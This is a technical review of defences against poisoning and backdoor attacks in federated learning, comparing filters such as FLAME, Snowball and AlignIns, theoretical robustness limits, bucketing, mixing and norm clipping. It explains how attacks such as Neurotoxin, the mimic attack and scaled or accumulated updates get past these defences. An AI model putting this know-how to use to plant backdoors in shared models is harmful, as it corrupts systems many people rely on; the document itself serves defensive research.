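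The FLAME results of Abacha and colleagues show a similar pattern. They tested three attacks on each of four datasets, with 20 clients, four of them malicious. FLAME's false rejection rate was between 31.4% and 32.0% in all twelve cases, from handwritten digits to CIFAR-100. Rejecting five of the 16 honest clients and keeping 11 would give a rate of 31.25%, and 11 is the smallest majority of 20. FLAME seems to have kept the smallest cluster its rule allows, almost regardless of the data. Snowball, another clustering filter, had a rate of about 87.6% throughout, close to the 87.5% that would result from keeping only two of the 16 honest clients.

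AlignIns uses a relative threshold, so it rejects at least one update in practically every round, even when all the clients are honest. If the scores followed a bell curve, 32% of updates would fall outside one standard deviation on each test, and two independent tests would together reject 53%.

An obvious attack can lower the false rejection rate. Suppose four of 20 clients are malicious and share the same extreme score, while the honest scores are clustered at a distance D from it. The standard deviation is then about 0.4D, so the attackers are 2.5 standard deviations from the median and get rejected, while the honest clients are well inside the threshold. This may be why Abacha and colleagues found a false rejection rate of only 6% for AlignIns against a fixed trigger on CIFAR-100, where it caught every attacker, but 40% on CIFAR-10, where it caught a third of them. A rate measured during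 an easily detected attack could therefore greatly understate the rate in ordinary rounds, when nobody attacks and the threshold falls among the honest clients.

Loosening the threshold can let more attacks succeed. On uneven CIFAR-10 with a fixed trigger, Xu and colleagues found that doubling the standard threshold raised the attack success rate from 1.7% to 57%. Halving the standard threshold lowered it to 0.6%, but also reduced the share of triggered images labelled correctly from 81% to 76%. On CIFAR-100, the doubled threshold was the best of the settings they tried, with attack success still below 1% and more triggered images labelled correctly.

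A stricter threshold can even let the backdoor in. Against an attack that keeps malicious models close to the global one, halving only the cosine threshold raised attack success on CIFAR-10 from 2% to 64%, while halving both thresholds gave 3%. The stricter cosine threshold may have removed honest updates and left the attackers with a larger share of the average, though a single run could also produce this result by chance.

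### A noisier average

Each client trains on a limited sample of data in random order, so its update contains noise. If the noise is independent between clients and has variance σ², the noise in an average of k updates has variance σ²/k. A filter that rejects a share r of the honest updates therefore multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − r).

Abacha and colleagues have 16 honest clients. A false rejection rate of 31.9% leaves about 11 of them and multiplies the variance of the averaged update by about 1.5. A rate of 87.6% leaves about two and multiplies the variance by about eight. The typical size of the noise is the square root of the variance, so it grows by factors of about 1.2 and 2.8. Krum, which keeps one update, would have 16 times the variance of an average over all 16 honest clients.

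This calculation assumes that the filter drops honest updates without regard to their noise. Real filters tend to drop the updates furthest from the others, including some that are far away only because they are unusually noisy. The average of the remaining updates may therefore be less noisy than the formula predicts.

Xu and colleagues derived a related upper bound on the expected squared error of the AlignIns filter. If the filter keeps only honest updates, the bound is proportional to the number of honest clients divided by the number kept, which gives the same factors of 1.5 and eight. The bound multiplies this ratio by the sum of two terms, one for the noise in clients' training and one for the differences between their data. It stays above zero even when the filter keeps every honest client and the true error from filtering is zero, so it is a better guide to how the error can grow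 than to its size.

The server can make up for the extra noise by taking smaller steps over more rounds or by inviting more clients to each round. These remedies require more time and communication, and an experiment with a fixed number of rounds and clients doesn't allow for them.

### Rejecting the same clients repeatedly

A filter that rejects honest clients at random can have the same false rejection rate as one that concentrates its rejections on a few of them. In the toy model, if a filter rejects every honest client 32% of the time, the global model fluctuates around the correct value of 2. If it instead rejects the two unusual clients 83% of the time and the other eight 19% of the time, the overall rate is still 32%, but the global model fluctuates around about 0.5. The loss for the two unusual clients is then about 91, compared with 64 at the correct solution.

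Those two rates come from the earlier example of five clients often rejected by FedMAST, the filter that Subramanian and colleagues built. The same pattern appeared across their six main experiments, where five client partitions (fixed portions of the training data) accounted for 33.2% of false rejections but 6.5% of appearances by honest clients. FedMAST rejected these five 69% of the time. Its overall false rejection rate was 13.5%, which implies a rate below 10% for the other clients.

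Label imbalance doesn't explain why some clients are rejected so often. In the run with the 83% figure, the most common class made up 43.3% of the often-rejected clients' data, compared with 45.9% across all clients. When Subramanian and colleagues varied α from 0.3 to 0.7 in further runs against the same attack, the five most-rejected partitions still had a combined false rejection rate of 82% to 93%.

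Part of the explanation may be that one of FedMAST's tests keeps a running score for each client. The test can reject clients whose scores are above both the 85th percentile and a fixed minimum. Because the score changes slowly, a client that enters the top 15% is likely to stay there for several appearances, and the test would then reject it repeatedly even if its data were ordinary. Removing the running score would also weaken the defence, because it helps FedMAST catch attackers whose individual updates look harmless.

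### What earlier filters cost in one comparison

Abacha and colleagues provide the most useful side-by-side figures, because they report false rejection rates and accuracies from the same experiments. All 20 clients, four of them malicious, took part in each of 100 rounds, with α = 0.5. The table averages the results over three attacks, and the numbers in brackets are differences from FedAvg in percentage points.

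| Dataset | Filter | Detection (%) | False rejection (%) | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | None (FedAvg) | 0 | 0 | 90.05 |
| | FLShield | 12.3 | 7.1 | 89.86 (−0.19) |
| | AlignIns | 33.0 | 41.5 | 87.59 (−2.46) |
| | FLAME | 99.9 | 31.9 | 83.30 (−6.75) |
| | FedGrad | 67.0 | 74.6 | 81.74 (−8.31) |
| | Snowball | 100 | 87.6 | 54.86 (−35.19) |
| CIFAR-100 | None (FedAvg) | 0 | 0 | 69.75 |
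| | FLShield | 29.3 | 2.9 | 69.69 (−0.06) |
| | AlignIns | 98.6 | 14.9 | 65.44 (−4.31) |
| | FLAME | 100 | 31.9 | 56.75 (−13.00) |
| | FedGrad | 67.0 | 62.4 | 55.02 (−14.73) |
| | Snowball | 100 | 87.6 | 44.93 (−24.82) |

FLShield checks updates against held-out data at trusted participants, and FedGrad looks for anomalies in the final layer. FLAME lost 6.75 and 13.00 points compared with FedAvg. Abacha and colleagues give these losses as 4.35 and 9.93 points in their text, but those are the gaps between FLAME and their own defence, FedSurrogate.

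The Snowball figures come from a variant in which Abacha and colleagues left out the second detector's warm-up stage to fit within 100 rounds. The results are good evidence about a filter that keeps two honest updates in 16, but weaker evidence about Snowball as designed.

In the table, defences that reject more honest updates generally have lower accuracy, but AlignIns is an exception. On CIFAR-10 it rejected more honest updates than FLAME but lost about a third as much accuracy. The malicious updates it accepted account for some of this difference. AlignIns missed two-thirds of the malicious updates, so it averaged together about 12 updates, nine honest and three malicious, while FLAME averaged together 11, all honest. Malicious updates also train the model on the main task, and in these experiments the attackers made five passes over their data in each round while honest clients made two.

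Against Neurotoxin, FedGrad rejected 98% of honest updates and only 1% of malicious ones, so the model learned almost entirely from the four attackers. It reached 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with an attack success rate of nearly 100%. In the same setting, Snowball rejected every attacker but kept only about two honest updates per round, and accuracy was 34%. FedAvg under attack benefits from the attackers' training, so using it as the baseline makes a good filter look slightly worse than it is. FedAvg reached 90.25% accuracy under a fixed-trigger attack and 89.20% without any attack.

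### Separating noise from bias

Abacha and colleagues repeated the comparison with data split evenly among the clients. Every client then has roughly the same mix of classes, so a filter can't bias the model by excluding an unusual one. These are the losses against FedAvg, in percentage points:

| Filter | CIFAR-10, even | CIFAR-10, uneven | CIFAR-100, even | CIFAR-100, uneven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
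| AlignIns | 1.19 | 2.46 | 2.35 | 4.31 |
| FLAME | 3.57 | 6.75 | 11.51 | 13.00 |
| Snowball | 5.02 | 35.19 | 17.67 | 24.82 |

With an even split, Snowball's loss on CIFAR-10 falls from 35 points to five. Abacha and colleagues don't report false rejection rates for this split, but Snowball's rate hardly changed between datasets and attacks, so it probably kept about two honest clients here too. If so, two updates were nearly enough only when any two clients could represent the rest.

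Bias does not account for all of the other 30 points. When clients have different data, their updates vary more, so an average of two updates also fluctuates more between rounds. Snowball's accuracy on uneven CIFAR-10 was 70%, 61% and 34% against the three attacks, although it detected all the attackers and had the same false rejection rate each time. If the model shifted each round towards the data of the last two clients whose updates it had received, its accuracy in any one round would depend partly on chance. Accuracy in each of the last few dozen rounds would show whether the model was still fluctuating or had settled at a poor solution.

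Snowball lost 25 points on CIFAR-100, and about 18 of those remained when data was spread evenly across clients, so excluding unusual clients can't be the main cause of that loss. FLAME lost 11.5 points there even with similar data across clients, which is a lot for a filter that should only have increased the variance by half. FLAME also clips updates and adds noise, which more likely explain its loss.

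### Why similar rates have different costs

Other studies found similar false rejection rates with much smaller losses. In the run where Subramanian and colleagues checked the label mixes, FedMAST rejected about 24% of honest updates, and accuracy fell by only half a point. When Kim and colleagues tried different outlier rules with DifFense and one attacker, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.4% at a false rejection rate of 6.7% and 88.3% at a rate of 23.2%. In BackFed, FLAME rejected 39% of honest updates and accuracy fell by about two points, compared with nearly seven in Abacha and colleagues' experiments.

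How much a model loses when updates are discarded probably depends a great deal on how much training it has left. FedMAST's model was at 95.7% accuracy before the attack began in round 20. BackFed's FedAvg model needed 2,000 rounds to reach 74% on the same dataset with the same number of clients per round. The settings differ, but a model that reaches 95.7% on uneven data within 20 rounds almost certainly started out well trained. Such a model has little left to learn, so it can lose a quarter of its honest updates without much effect. Kim and colleagues trained for 300 rounds, three times as many as Abacha and colleagues, which gave the model more time to make up for noisy averages.

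The effect of discarding updates also depends on the number of clients. With 20 clients, each holds about a twentieth of the training data, and one client may have a large share of some class. With 100 clients, five together hold about a twentieth, and others are likely to have similar examples. This makes it easier for Subramanian and colleagues' model to do without five clients, even if those clients' updates are hardly ever used.

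Implementation can matter as much as the type of filter. Kim and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the number of attackers and had it discard only that many updates. Its accuracy was within about a point of FedAvg's with one, two or three attackers, and sometimes higher. With α = 0.9, their clients' data were also more alike than in Xu and colleagues' uneven split, where Multi-Krum lost 14 points without an attack.

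The standard benchmarks may also understate the harm of repeated rejection. A Dirichlet split of CIFAR-10 varies how many pictures of dogs or lorries each client has, but all the dog pictures come from the same collection. If an often-rejected client has an ordinary mix of labels, as FedMAST's did, its images contain little that the model can't learn from other clients. Rejecting a hospital with an unusual scanner, or a phone user who writes in a minority dialect, could do much more damage, because no other client could supply their data.

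Subramanian and colleagues set aside 20% of each client's data for local testing, so they could have measured directly what the five often-rejected clients lost, but they report accuracy only on the shared test set.

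## Why differing client data set a limit on robust training

A server can't always tell unusual honest clients from attackers, so any rule it uses will be wrong in some cases. Suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter, x. Each client has the loss (x − a)²/2, so its own best value is a. Eight clients have a = 0 and two have a = 5. If all ten are honest, the best shared value is the average, 1. If the server drops the two outliers, the model converges to 0 instead, however many rounds the server runs.

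If the two outliers are attackers, 0 is the right answer and the same rule gives it. The server receives the same updates whether the outliers are honest or malicious, so it ends at the same x. The average honest loss exceeds its minimum by (x − 1)²/2 if they are honest and by x²/2 if they are malicious. The worst-case excess is smallest at x = 0.5, where it is 0.125 in both cases.

### Byzantine clients, gradient dissimilarity and robust rules

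Theorists call a client Byzantine if it can send the server anything. The term comes from work in the 1980s on how computers can agree when some of them fail or send false messages, so it covers broken hardware as well as attackers. Suppose f of the n clients are Byzantine. The goal is to minimise L, the average loss of the n − f honest clients. In most of the theorems, each client sends the gradient of its loss, which carries the same information as an update from a single training step.

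Gradient dissimilarity measures how much the honest clients disagree. The simplest version assumes a number G such that, at every x,

average over honest clients of ‖∇Lᵢ(x) − ∇L(x)‖² ≤ G²

In the example with ten honest clients, eight gradients differ from the average gradient by 1 and two differ by 4, so G² = (8 × 1 + 2 × 16)/10 = 4.

The second definition describes the aggregation rule. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call a rule (f, κ)-robust if, for every possible set of n − f honest updates,

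‖output − honest average‖² ≤ κ × (average squared distance of the honest updates from their average)

κ is the worst-case ratio that Bareilles and colleagues used to compare Krum with Multi-Krum, and a smaller κ means a more accurate rule. The condition has to hold for every possible set of honest clients because the server can't identify the real one.

No rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f). At x = 0 in the example, eight clients send a step of 0 and two send a step of 5. With f = 2, the eight zeros could be the whole honest set. Because they don't differ, a (2, κ)-robust rule has to output exactly 0, not the compromise of 0.5. But the honest set could also be the two 5s and six of the zeros. Their average is 1.25, and their average squared distance from it is about 4.69. The rule's squared error is then 1.25² ≈ 1.56, a third of 4.69, so κ must be at least a third, which is the value of f/(n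 − 2f) here.

### A floor that more training can't lower

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved that the problem affects every algorithm. If a fraction δ of the clients may be Byzantine, there are honest losses for which the squared gradient norm ‖∇L‖², which would be zero at the honest optimum, stays above a constant times δG². The excess loss stays above a constant times δG²/μ, where μ measures how sharply the loss curves. Both limits hold however many gradients the clients compute.

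The proof relies on the same ambiguity as the opening example. The server should ignore a strange update from an attacker but use one from a client with unusual data. Because it can't tell the two apart, it must get at least one case wrong.

Karimireddy and colleagues also used this principle to build the mimic attack, in which every malicious client copies the update of one chosen honest client. A filter can't reject the copies without rejecting the original. The researchers tested the attack on MNIST with 25 clients, five of them malicious, and gave each honest client images from only a few classes. Plain averaging still reached 93% accuracy, but Krum fell to 37%. The copies give one client's data more weight, which does little harm to an average but can decide the outcome for a rule like Krum that selects the most typical update.

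### The breakdown point

A single G for every x is often unrealistic. Suppose that one client's loss is x²/2 and another client's loss doesn't depend on x at all. Their gradients are x and 0, and the average squared distance from their mean is x²/4, which grows without limit as x moves away from zero. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that this happens in ordinary least-squares regression. They use a looser condition, (G, B)-dissimilarity, which lets the disagreement grow with the gradient:

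average over honest clients of ‖∇Lᵢ(x) − ∇L(x)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇L(x)‖²

Roughly, G reflects disagreement about where the best model is, and B reflects differences in how steep the clients' losses are.

Under this condition, no algorithm can guarantee any limit on the error unless f/n is below the breakdown point, 1/(2 + B²). The breakdown point is the familiar one half when B = 0, and it falls to a third when B² = 1, a quarter when B² = 2 and a tenth when B² = 8.

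An example with three clients shows how differing data limit robust training. The first client has the loss (x − z)²/2, the second has a constant loss and the third has the loss x²/2. One of the three is malicious. If it is the third, x = z minimises the honest clients' average loss, and if it is the first, x = 0 does. The second client's loss is the same for every x, so it doesn't help determine which case holds. In both cases the honest clients satisfy the condition with G = 0 and B² = 1, which puts the breakdown point at exactly one third. The error can be arbitrarily large because z can be.

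The general proof has the same structure. Two groups of f clients disagree about the answer, and the n − 2f clients between them have losses flat enough to give little evidence for either side. Below the breakdown point, Allouah and colleagues proved that the excess loss can still be at least

(1/8μ) × fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f)

With 20 clients, four of them Byzantine, the second factor is 0.33G² when B² = 0, 0.5G² when B² = 1, and G² when B² = 2. At B² = 3 the denominator is zero, so the guarantee no longer holds.

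Operators can't easily use these numbers to decide how many attackers they can tolerate, because they would need to know B for a neural network on data they can't see. The result is still a reason not to treat "fewer than half" as a safe margin when clients' data differ.

### Slow convergence and residual error

The theory can separate slow convergence from settling at the wrong solution. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues showed that robust training with exact gradients reaches, after T rounds,

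‖∇L‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4CΔ/T

Here Δ is the excess loss at the start and C measures how quickly the gradient can change. More rounds shrink the second term towards zero but do not change the first.

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, found lower limits for both parts. The residual error, measured by the gradient norm, can't in general fall below a constant times √κ·G. To bring the rest of the error down to ε on non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, the number of times that each honest client has to compute a gradient is at least of the order of

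(CΔ/ε²) × [1 + σ²/(hε²) + κσ²/ε²]

where h is the number of honest clients and σ² is the variance of the noise that each client adds by training on a random sample of its data. The first term in the brackets is the work needed without noise. The second is the cost of noise under ordinary averaging, which falls as more clients join. The third comes from the robust rule and doesn't fall with more clients.

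With 20 clients, four of them Byzantine, and the lowest possible κ, the third term is about five times the second. With 200 clients and the same share of attackers, it is about 53 times the second. These ratios are rough because the formula leaves out constant factors. Shi and colleagues also considered the worst rule that satisfies the definition for a given κ, and a particular rule may average out noise much better.

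They then used acceleration and noise reduction to design training methods that match their limits up to logarithmic factors. A better optimiser can therefore recover some of the lost speed, but the residual error remains.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, extended the analysis to (G, B)-dissimilarity. With noisy gradients, the part of the squared gradient norm that never vanishes is of the order of

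κG²/(1 − κB²) + κσ²/(1 − κB²)

and they proved that both terms are unavoidable for the basic method. With κ = 1/3, raising B² from 0 to 2 triples each term. The result requires κB² to be below 1, so a server whose clients' losses differ greatly in steepness needs a more accurate rule.

Under FedAvg, the server can suppress noise by taking smaller steps, but this doesn't remove the noise term here because the robust rule may err in the same direction every round. Clients can remove the term with momentum, by sending a running average of their recent gradients instead of the latest one. This makes the updates less noisy before the rule compares them. The G² term stays because clients with different data still have different gradients after averaging.

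Ruan and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 17 clients and no attackers. When the data were very uneven (α = 0.1) but the gradients had little noise, training with robust rules fell short of plain averaging, with or without momentum. When the data were nearly even (α = 10) and each gradient came from a single image, momentum closed most of the gap. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5, momentum helped in every test, but some gap remained, even without an attack.

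### Assuming too many attackers, or too few

A real server doesn't know f. It has to assume a number, f̂, and choose a rule that tolerates that many. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, worked out what happens when the assumption is wrong. If f̂ is at least f, there are honest losses for which the squared gradient norm stays, in the long run, at or above

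f̂G²/(n − f − f̂)

For n = 20 and f̂ = 4, the formula gives 0.25G² with no attackers and 0.33G² with four. If the server assumes eight attackers when there are four, the value triples to G². Chen and colleagues also proved that a suitable rule can match the formula up to a constant factor.

The opening example reaches this limit exactly. If all ten clients are honest but the server assumes two attackers, the formula gives 2 × 4/(10 − 0 − 2) = 1. The model ends at x = 0, where the average gradient is −1 and its square is also 1. Chen and colleagues' proof uses the same construction, and even its Byzantine clients follow the protocol honestly, so all of the error comes from the server's precaution against attackers.

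Assuming too few attackers can be much worse. Chen and colleagues proved that if f̂ is below f, the error grows without limit for some rules and losses. This can happen with the trimmed mean, which drops the f̂ highest and f̂ lowest values of each parameter. If more than f̂ attackers send enormous values, at least one of those values enters the average.

They tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients. The attackers, if any, sent random noise. These are percentage accuracies:

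| Assumed attackers (f̂) | No attackers, α = 0.1 | No attackers, α = 1 | Four attackers, α = 0.1 | Four attackers, α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 65.6 | 78.8 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 62.3 | 77.3 | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 53.0 | 77.1 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 76.8 | 11.5 | 24.0 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 76.8 | 54.6 | 74.2 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 75.0 | 43.7 | 72.5 |

With four attackers, a server that assumes three instead of four loses 43 points at α = 0.1 and 50 points at α = 1. If it assumes seven, it loses 11 points at α = 0.1 and 2 points at α = 1. Against this attack, an operator who is unsure of the number of attackers should therefore overestimate it. But the loss from overestimating depends heavily on the data. If nobody attacks, a server that assumes four attackers loses 2 points at α = 1 and 17 points at α = 0.1.

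At α = 0.1 and f̂ = 4, accuracy was higher with four attackers than with none, although the formula gives a higher error floor with attackers. The formula describes the worst case, whereas random noise is easy to trim. When the attackers supply many of the extreme values, the rule discards fewer honest ones, as a filter does during an obvious attack.

Random client selection makes it harder to choose f̂, the number of attackers the server assumes. In BackFed, the average round has one attacker among its ten clients, but about 26% of rounds have at least two and 6% have at least three. A server that assumes two attackers therefore underestimates the number in 6% of rounds. A server that assumes four almost never does, but for a typical round with one attacker, the formula then gives a floor of 0.8G², compared with about 0.29G² if the server assumes two.

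The evidence for overestimating the number of attackers is weaker for backdoors. When a server underestimates how many attackers are sending noise, accuracy collapses and the operator notices. Backdoor attackers try to keep accuracy high, so the same mistake would instead raise the attack success rate, which the operator can't measure without knowing the trigger.

### Bucketing

A server can't get below the floor, but many rules do much worse than the floor requires. When 11 of 20 honest clients send 0 and nine send 1, the median outputs 0, as Krum does, instead of the average of 0.45. Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, makes the updates more alike before the rule sees them:

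1. Shuffle the n updates at random.
2. Divide them into groups, called buckets, of s updates each.
3. Average the updates in each bucket.
4. Apply the robust rule to the bucket averages.

With s = 2, the 20 updates become ten averages, each 0, 0.5 or 1. About half the buckets contain one client of each kind, and the median of the ten averages is 0.5 in more than 98% of shuffles. This median is much closer to 0.45 than 0 is.

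Averaging updates in buckets of s makes the variance between honest buckets s times smaller than the variance between honest updates. But one attacker can corrupt a whole bucket. With s = 2, four malicious clients out of 20 can corrupt four of the ten buckets, raising the malicious share from 20% to as much as 40%. With s = 3 there are only seven buckets, and the same four clients could corrupt a majority.

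Karimireddy and colleagues tested s = 2 on MNIST. In the runs without attackers, they made some classes much rarer than others. The figures are percentage accuracies on uneven data:

| Rule | No attack | No attack, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| RFA | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
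| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |

With no attackers and no bucketing, Krum, RFA and the median learned only the two or three most common classes. Bucketing recovered most of the lost accuracy for RFA and the median, but less for Krum. The theoretical guarantee for Krum with bucketing does not apply here, because it requires malicious buckets to make up less than a quarter of the total. Five attackers among 25 clients are already too many to meet that condition when each bucket holds two clients (s = 2).

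Bucketing doesn't help in the opening example. Two unusual clients can affect at most two of the five pairs, so the average step is 0 in at least three pairs and the unusual clients still have no effect on the median. Bucketing works well when honest clients differ in many ways and a random pair is more representative than one client. It doesn't help a small minority that the rule has to treat as possible attackers.

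### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Bucketing also depends on luck, because an unfortunate shuffle can spread the attackers over as many buckets as possible. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues replaced the random groups with fixed ones. Their method, nearest-neighbour mixing, works as follows:

1. For each update, measure its distance to every update, including itself.
2. Select the n − f closest.
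3. Replace the update with the average of those n − f.
4. Apply the robust rule to the n mixed updates.

In the earlier example with 20 clients, 11 send 0 and nine send 1. If the server allows for four attackers, it replaces each update with the average of the 16 updates nearest to it, including itself. A client that sent 0 is averaged over 11 zeros and five ones, which gives 0.31, and a client that sent 1 is averaged over nine ones and seven zeros, which gives 0.56. The median is now 0.31, and its distance from the true average has fallen from 0.45 to 0.14. The result is not random.

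Allouah and colleagues call the method optimal because it brings κ down to the order of f/n, which matches the lower limit. For Krum and the median alone, κ doesn't approach zero even as the share of attackers does. But "optimal" describes how κ scales, and constant factors matter with few clients. Chen and colleagues give the proven limits with their constants, which lead to these values:

| Rule | 20 clients, f = 4 | 100 clients, f = 4 |
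| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| Krum | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| Mixing, then Krum | 18 | 2.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| Mixing, then trimmed mean | 7.3 | 0.42 |
| Lowest possible for any rule | 0.33 | 0.04 |

Mixing improves Krum's guarantee when 4% of clients are malicious but more than doubles the proven upper limit on κ when 20% are. For the trimmed mean, mixing worsens the limit in both columns. Because these are upper limits, the rules may perform far better than the table suggests, and Allouah and colleagues found large accuracy gains from mixing on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, the theorem isn't a good reason to expect those gains with 20 clients and four attackers.

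If an attacker's update lies close to the honest ones, it will be among their nearest neighbours, so the mixing step copies part of the backdoor into the honest clients' mixed updates. The final rule then can't remove the backdoor by rejecting the attacker. The error bound still holds, because a nearby update can't move the average far.

### Reducing the disagreement itself

The floor is proportional to G², so a server could also lower it by making honest clients' gradients more similar. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that this may happen without intervention if the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once. Each honest client's gradient is then zero at the shared optimum, so G = 0. As training proceeds, the honest updates all shrink, and an attacker who tries to derail training stands out more. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the model can then converge to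 the true optimum if B² and the share of attackers are small enough.

No single model can fit every client in the opening example, because one number can't be both 0 and 5. A large neural network can probably fit one client's photographs of dogs and another's of lorries, but it can't fit two clients who label identical inputs differently or follow the same phrase with different words. Chen and colleagues' losses at α = 0.1 also show that a model that could in principle fit every client may not reach good accuracy in a few hundred rounds. And a model with enough capacity to fit every client's data probably has enough to learn a backdoor too.

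Two papers from 2026 looked at where the disagreement comes from. In *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) derived G and B for regression instead of assuming them. In their model, each honest client has its own true parameters and draws τ new examples in every round. The part of the disagreement corresponding to B² shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, so clients can meet the condition on κB² by using larger batches. Larger batches don't reduce the part caused by differences between the clients' true parameters.

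This doesn't contradict the breakdown point. For linear regression, Toso and colleagues assume that every client's inputs have the same spread in every direction, so all clients' expected losses have the same curvature. The three-client example depended on one client having a flat loss, which this assumption rules out.

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), the same group goes further and gives up on a single model. Each client's model has two parts. A shared representation turns the input into a list of features, and a personal final layer, called the head, turns the features into a prediction. One round works like this:

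1. The server sends out the current representation.
2. Each client fits its own head to its data while holding the representation fixed.
3. On a second batch of data, the client computes how the representation should change and adds this to a running average.
4. The client sends the running average to the server but keeps the head.
5. The server combines what it receives with a robust rule and updates the representation.

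In the opening example, personal heads could learn a = 0 for eight clients and a = 5 for the other two, which would remove the conflict between them. Toso and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, differences between clients add no permanent term to the error. The remaining error shrinks with more rounds or more data per client. These assumptions are demanding, because one representation has to suit every client, training has to start close to it, κ has to be small, and each client has to fit its head exactly.

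The tests used 50 honest and five malicious clients per round. On CIFAR-10, where each client had images from only two classes, the method reached about 88% accuracy under the mimic attack, while a single shared model reached about 47%. Part of this gain reflects an easier task. If the test measures each client on its own two classes, always predicting the more common one would be right at least half the time, which beats the shared model. The gain was about 22 points on FEMNIST, where each client is one writer. In a regression task with exam scores from 139 schools, the method reduced the error by 3.5% to 18%.

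Personal heads are useful only if the operator accepts different models for different clients. The clients also still share a representation, which could contain a backdoor. Toso and colleagues tested the method only against attacks designed to lower accuracy.

### From optimisation error to backdoors

All these theorems limit the loss on honest clients' data, or the gradient of that loss. Honest data contain few triggered inputs, if any, so a backdoor hardly affects either quantity. A clean model and a model with a perfect backdoor can both have a gradient of zero. Chen and colleagues say their work concerns untargeted attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues describe backdoors as a challenging open problem and concentrate on overall accuracy.

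A guarantee of robustness is therefore compatible with a successful attack. With 20 clients, four of them attackers, the best possible rule has κ = 1/3. In every round, its output can differ from the honest average by 0.58 times the typical spread of the honest updates. An attack like Neurotoxin may need only a small but steady push on rarely changed parameters. The size of the push needed depends on the model and the trigger, and the theorems include neither.

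The lower limits don't transfer directly either. They describe the worst possible combination of honest data and malicious updates, while a backdoor attacker must preserve main-task accuracy, which restricts the updates it can send. The limits also assume that the server has only the updates. Ruan and colleagues note that defences with a clean dataset at the server fall outside their framework. Such a defence might recognise an honest outlier that a rule based only on updates would have to reject, although servers often have no such dataset.

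The argument about indistinguishable clients also applies to backdoors. Suppose one phone user often follows the words "my bank is" with the name of a small bank. An attacker who wants every phone to suggest that bank can train on the same sentences and send the same update. The server can't learn the phrase from the honest user without also learning it from the attacker. None of the theorems derives a minimum attack success rate from this conflict.

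## Clipping updates and adding noise

The server applies the same length limit to every update, clipping those that exceed it, and adds random noise to every new global model, without trying to identify malicious clients. Clipping may shrink any honest client's update, but it doesn't discard the whole update as a filter can.

### What a length limit does

The length of an update, or its norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, written ‖Δ‖. Given a limit M, the server replaces each update with

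clip(Δ) = Δ × min(1, M/‖Δ‖)

Updates shorter than M stay as they are. The server shrinks longer ones to length M without changing their direction.

In a model with two parameters, an honest client with unusual data might send the update (3, 4), which has length 5. An attacker might scale up its update and send (−12, 16), which has length 20.

| Limit | Honest update | Malicious update |
| --- | --- | --- |
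| None | (3, 4), length 5 | (−12, 16), length 20 |
| M = 4 | (2.4, 3.2), length 4 | (−2.4, 3.2), length 4 |
| M = 1 | (0.6, 0.8), length 1 | (−0.6, 0.8), length 1 |

A clipping limit of M = 4 shortens the attacker's update by 80% and the honest client's by 20%. In an average of ten updates, the attacker's contribution falls from length 2 to 0.4. Lowering the limit to 1 reduces it to 0.1, but also reduces the honest client's contribution from 0.4 to 0.1.

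*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. It took part in every round, knew the clipping limit, and multiplied its update by 30 to cancel the averaging. In most rounds, about 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 5 didn't stop the attack, but a limit of 3 did, because it restricted the attacker's update to a length of 0.1 before multiplication. The limit of 3 had almost no effect on accuracy.

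Clipping could also work alongside secure aggregation, where the server can't see individual updates. Each client would have to prove cryptographically that its update was within the limit, but Sun and colleagues described doing this efficiently as an open research problem.

### Tight limits

In the first section's toy model, eight clients have a best value of 0, two have a best value of 10, and the correct shared value is 2. If the model starts at 18, FedAvg moves it by 8 in the first round. With M = 1, no round can move it by more than 1, and the model takes 20 rounds to get within 1 of the correct value, compared with four under FedAvg.

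The model then continues past 2 and settles at 0.5. There the eight similar clients send −0.25 each, which is within the limit. The two unusual clients send +4.75 each, which the server cuts to +1, so the two groups cancel out. The average loss is 18.25, compared with 16 at the correct value and 20 if a filter excluded the unusual clients. More rounds or smaller server steps would still leave the model at 0.5. With M = 2 it would settle at 1, and with M = 4 or more it would settle at the correct value.

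The bias arises because honest clients' updates differ in length, since some clients have more data, train for more steps or have data that the current model handles badly. If the updates all had the same length, clipping would shrink them equally and only slow training.

A moderate limit may cost little, and norm clipping lost only 1.5 points of accuracy in BackFed's attack-free runs.

### Loose limits

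Clipping limits how much an attacker can contribute in one round, but the attacker can build up the same change over several rounds. With M = 4 and ten clients, five clipped updates in the same direction add up to a length of 2, which the attacker could have contributed in one round without clipping. Honest training may undo some of this between attacks, but Neurotoxin avoids that by changing parameters that honest clients rarely update.

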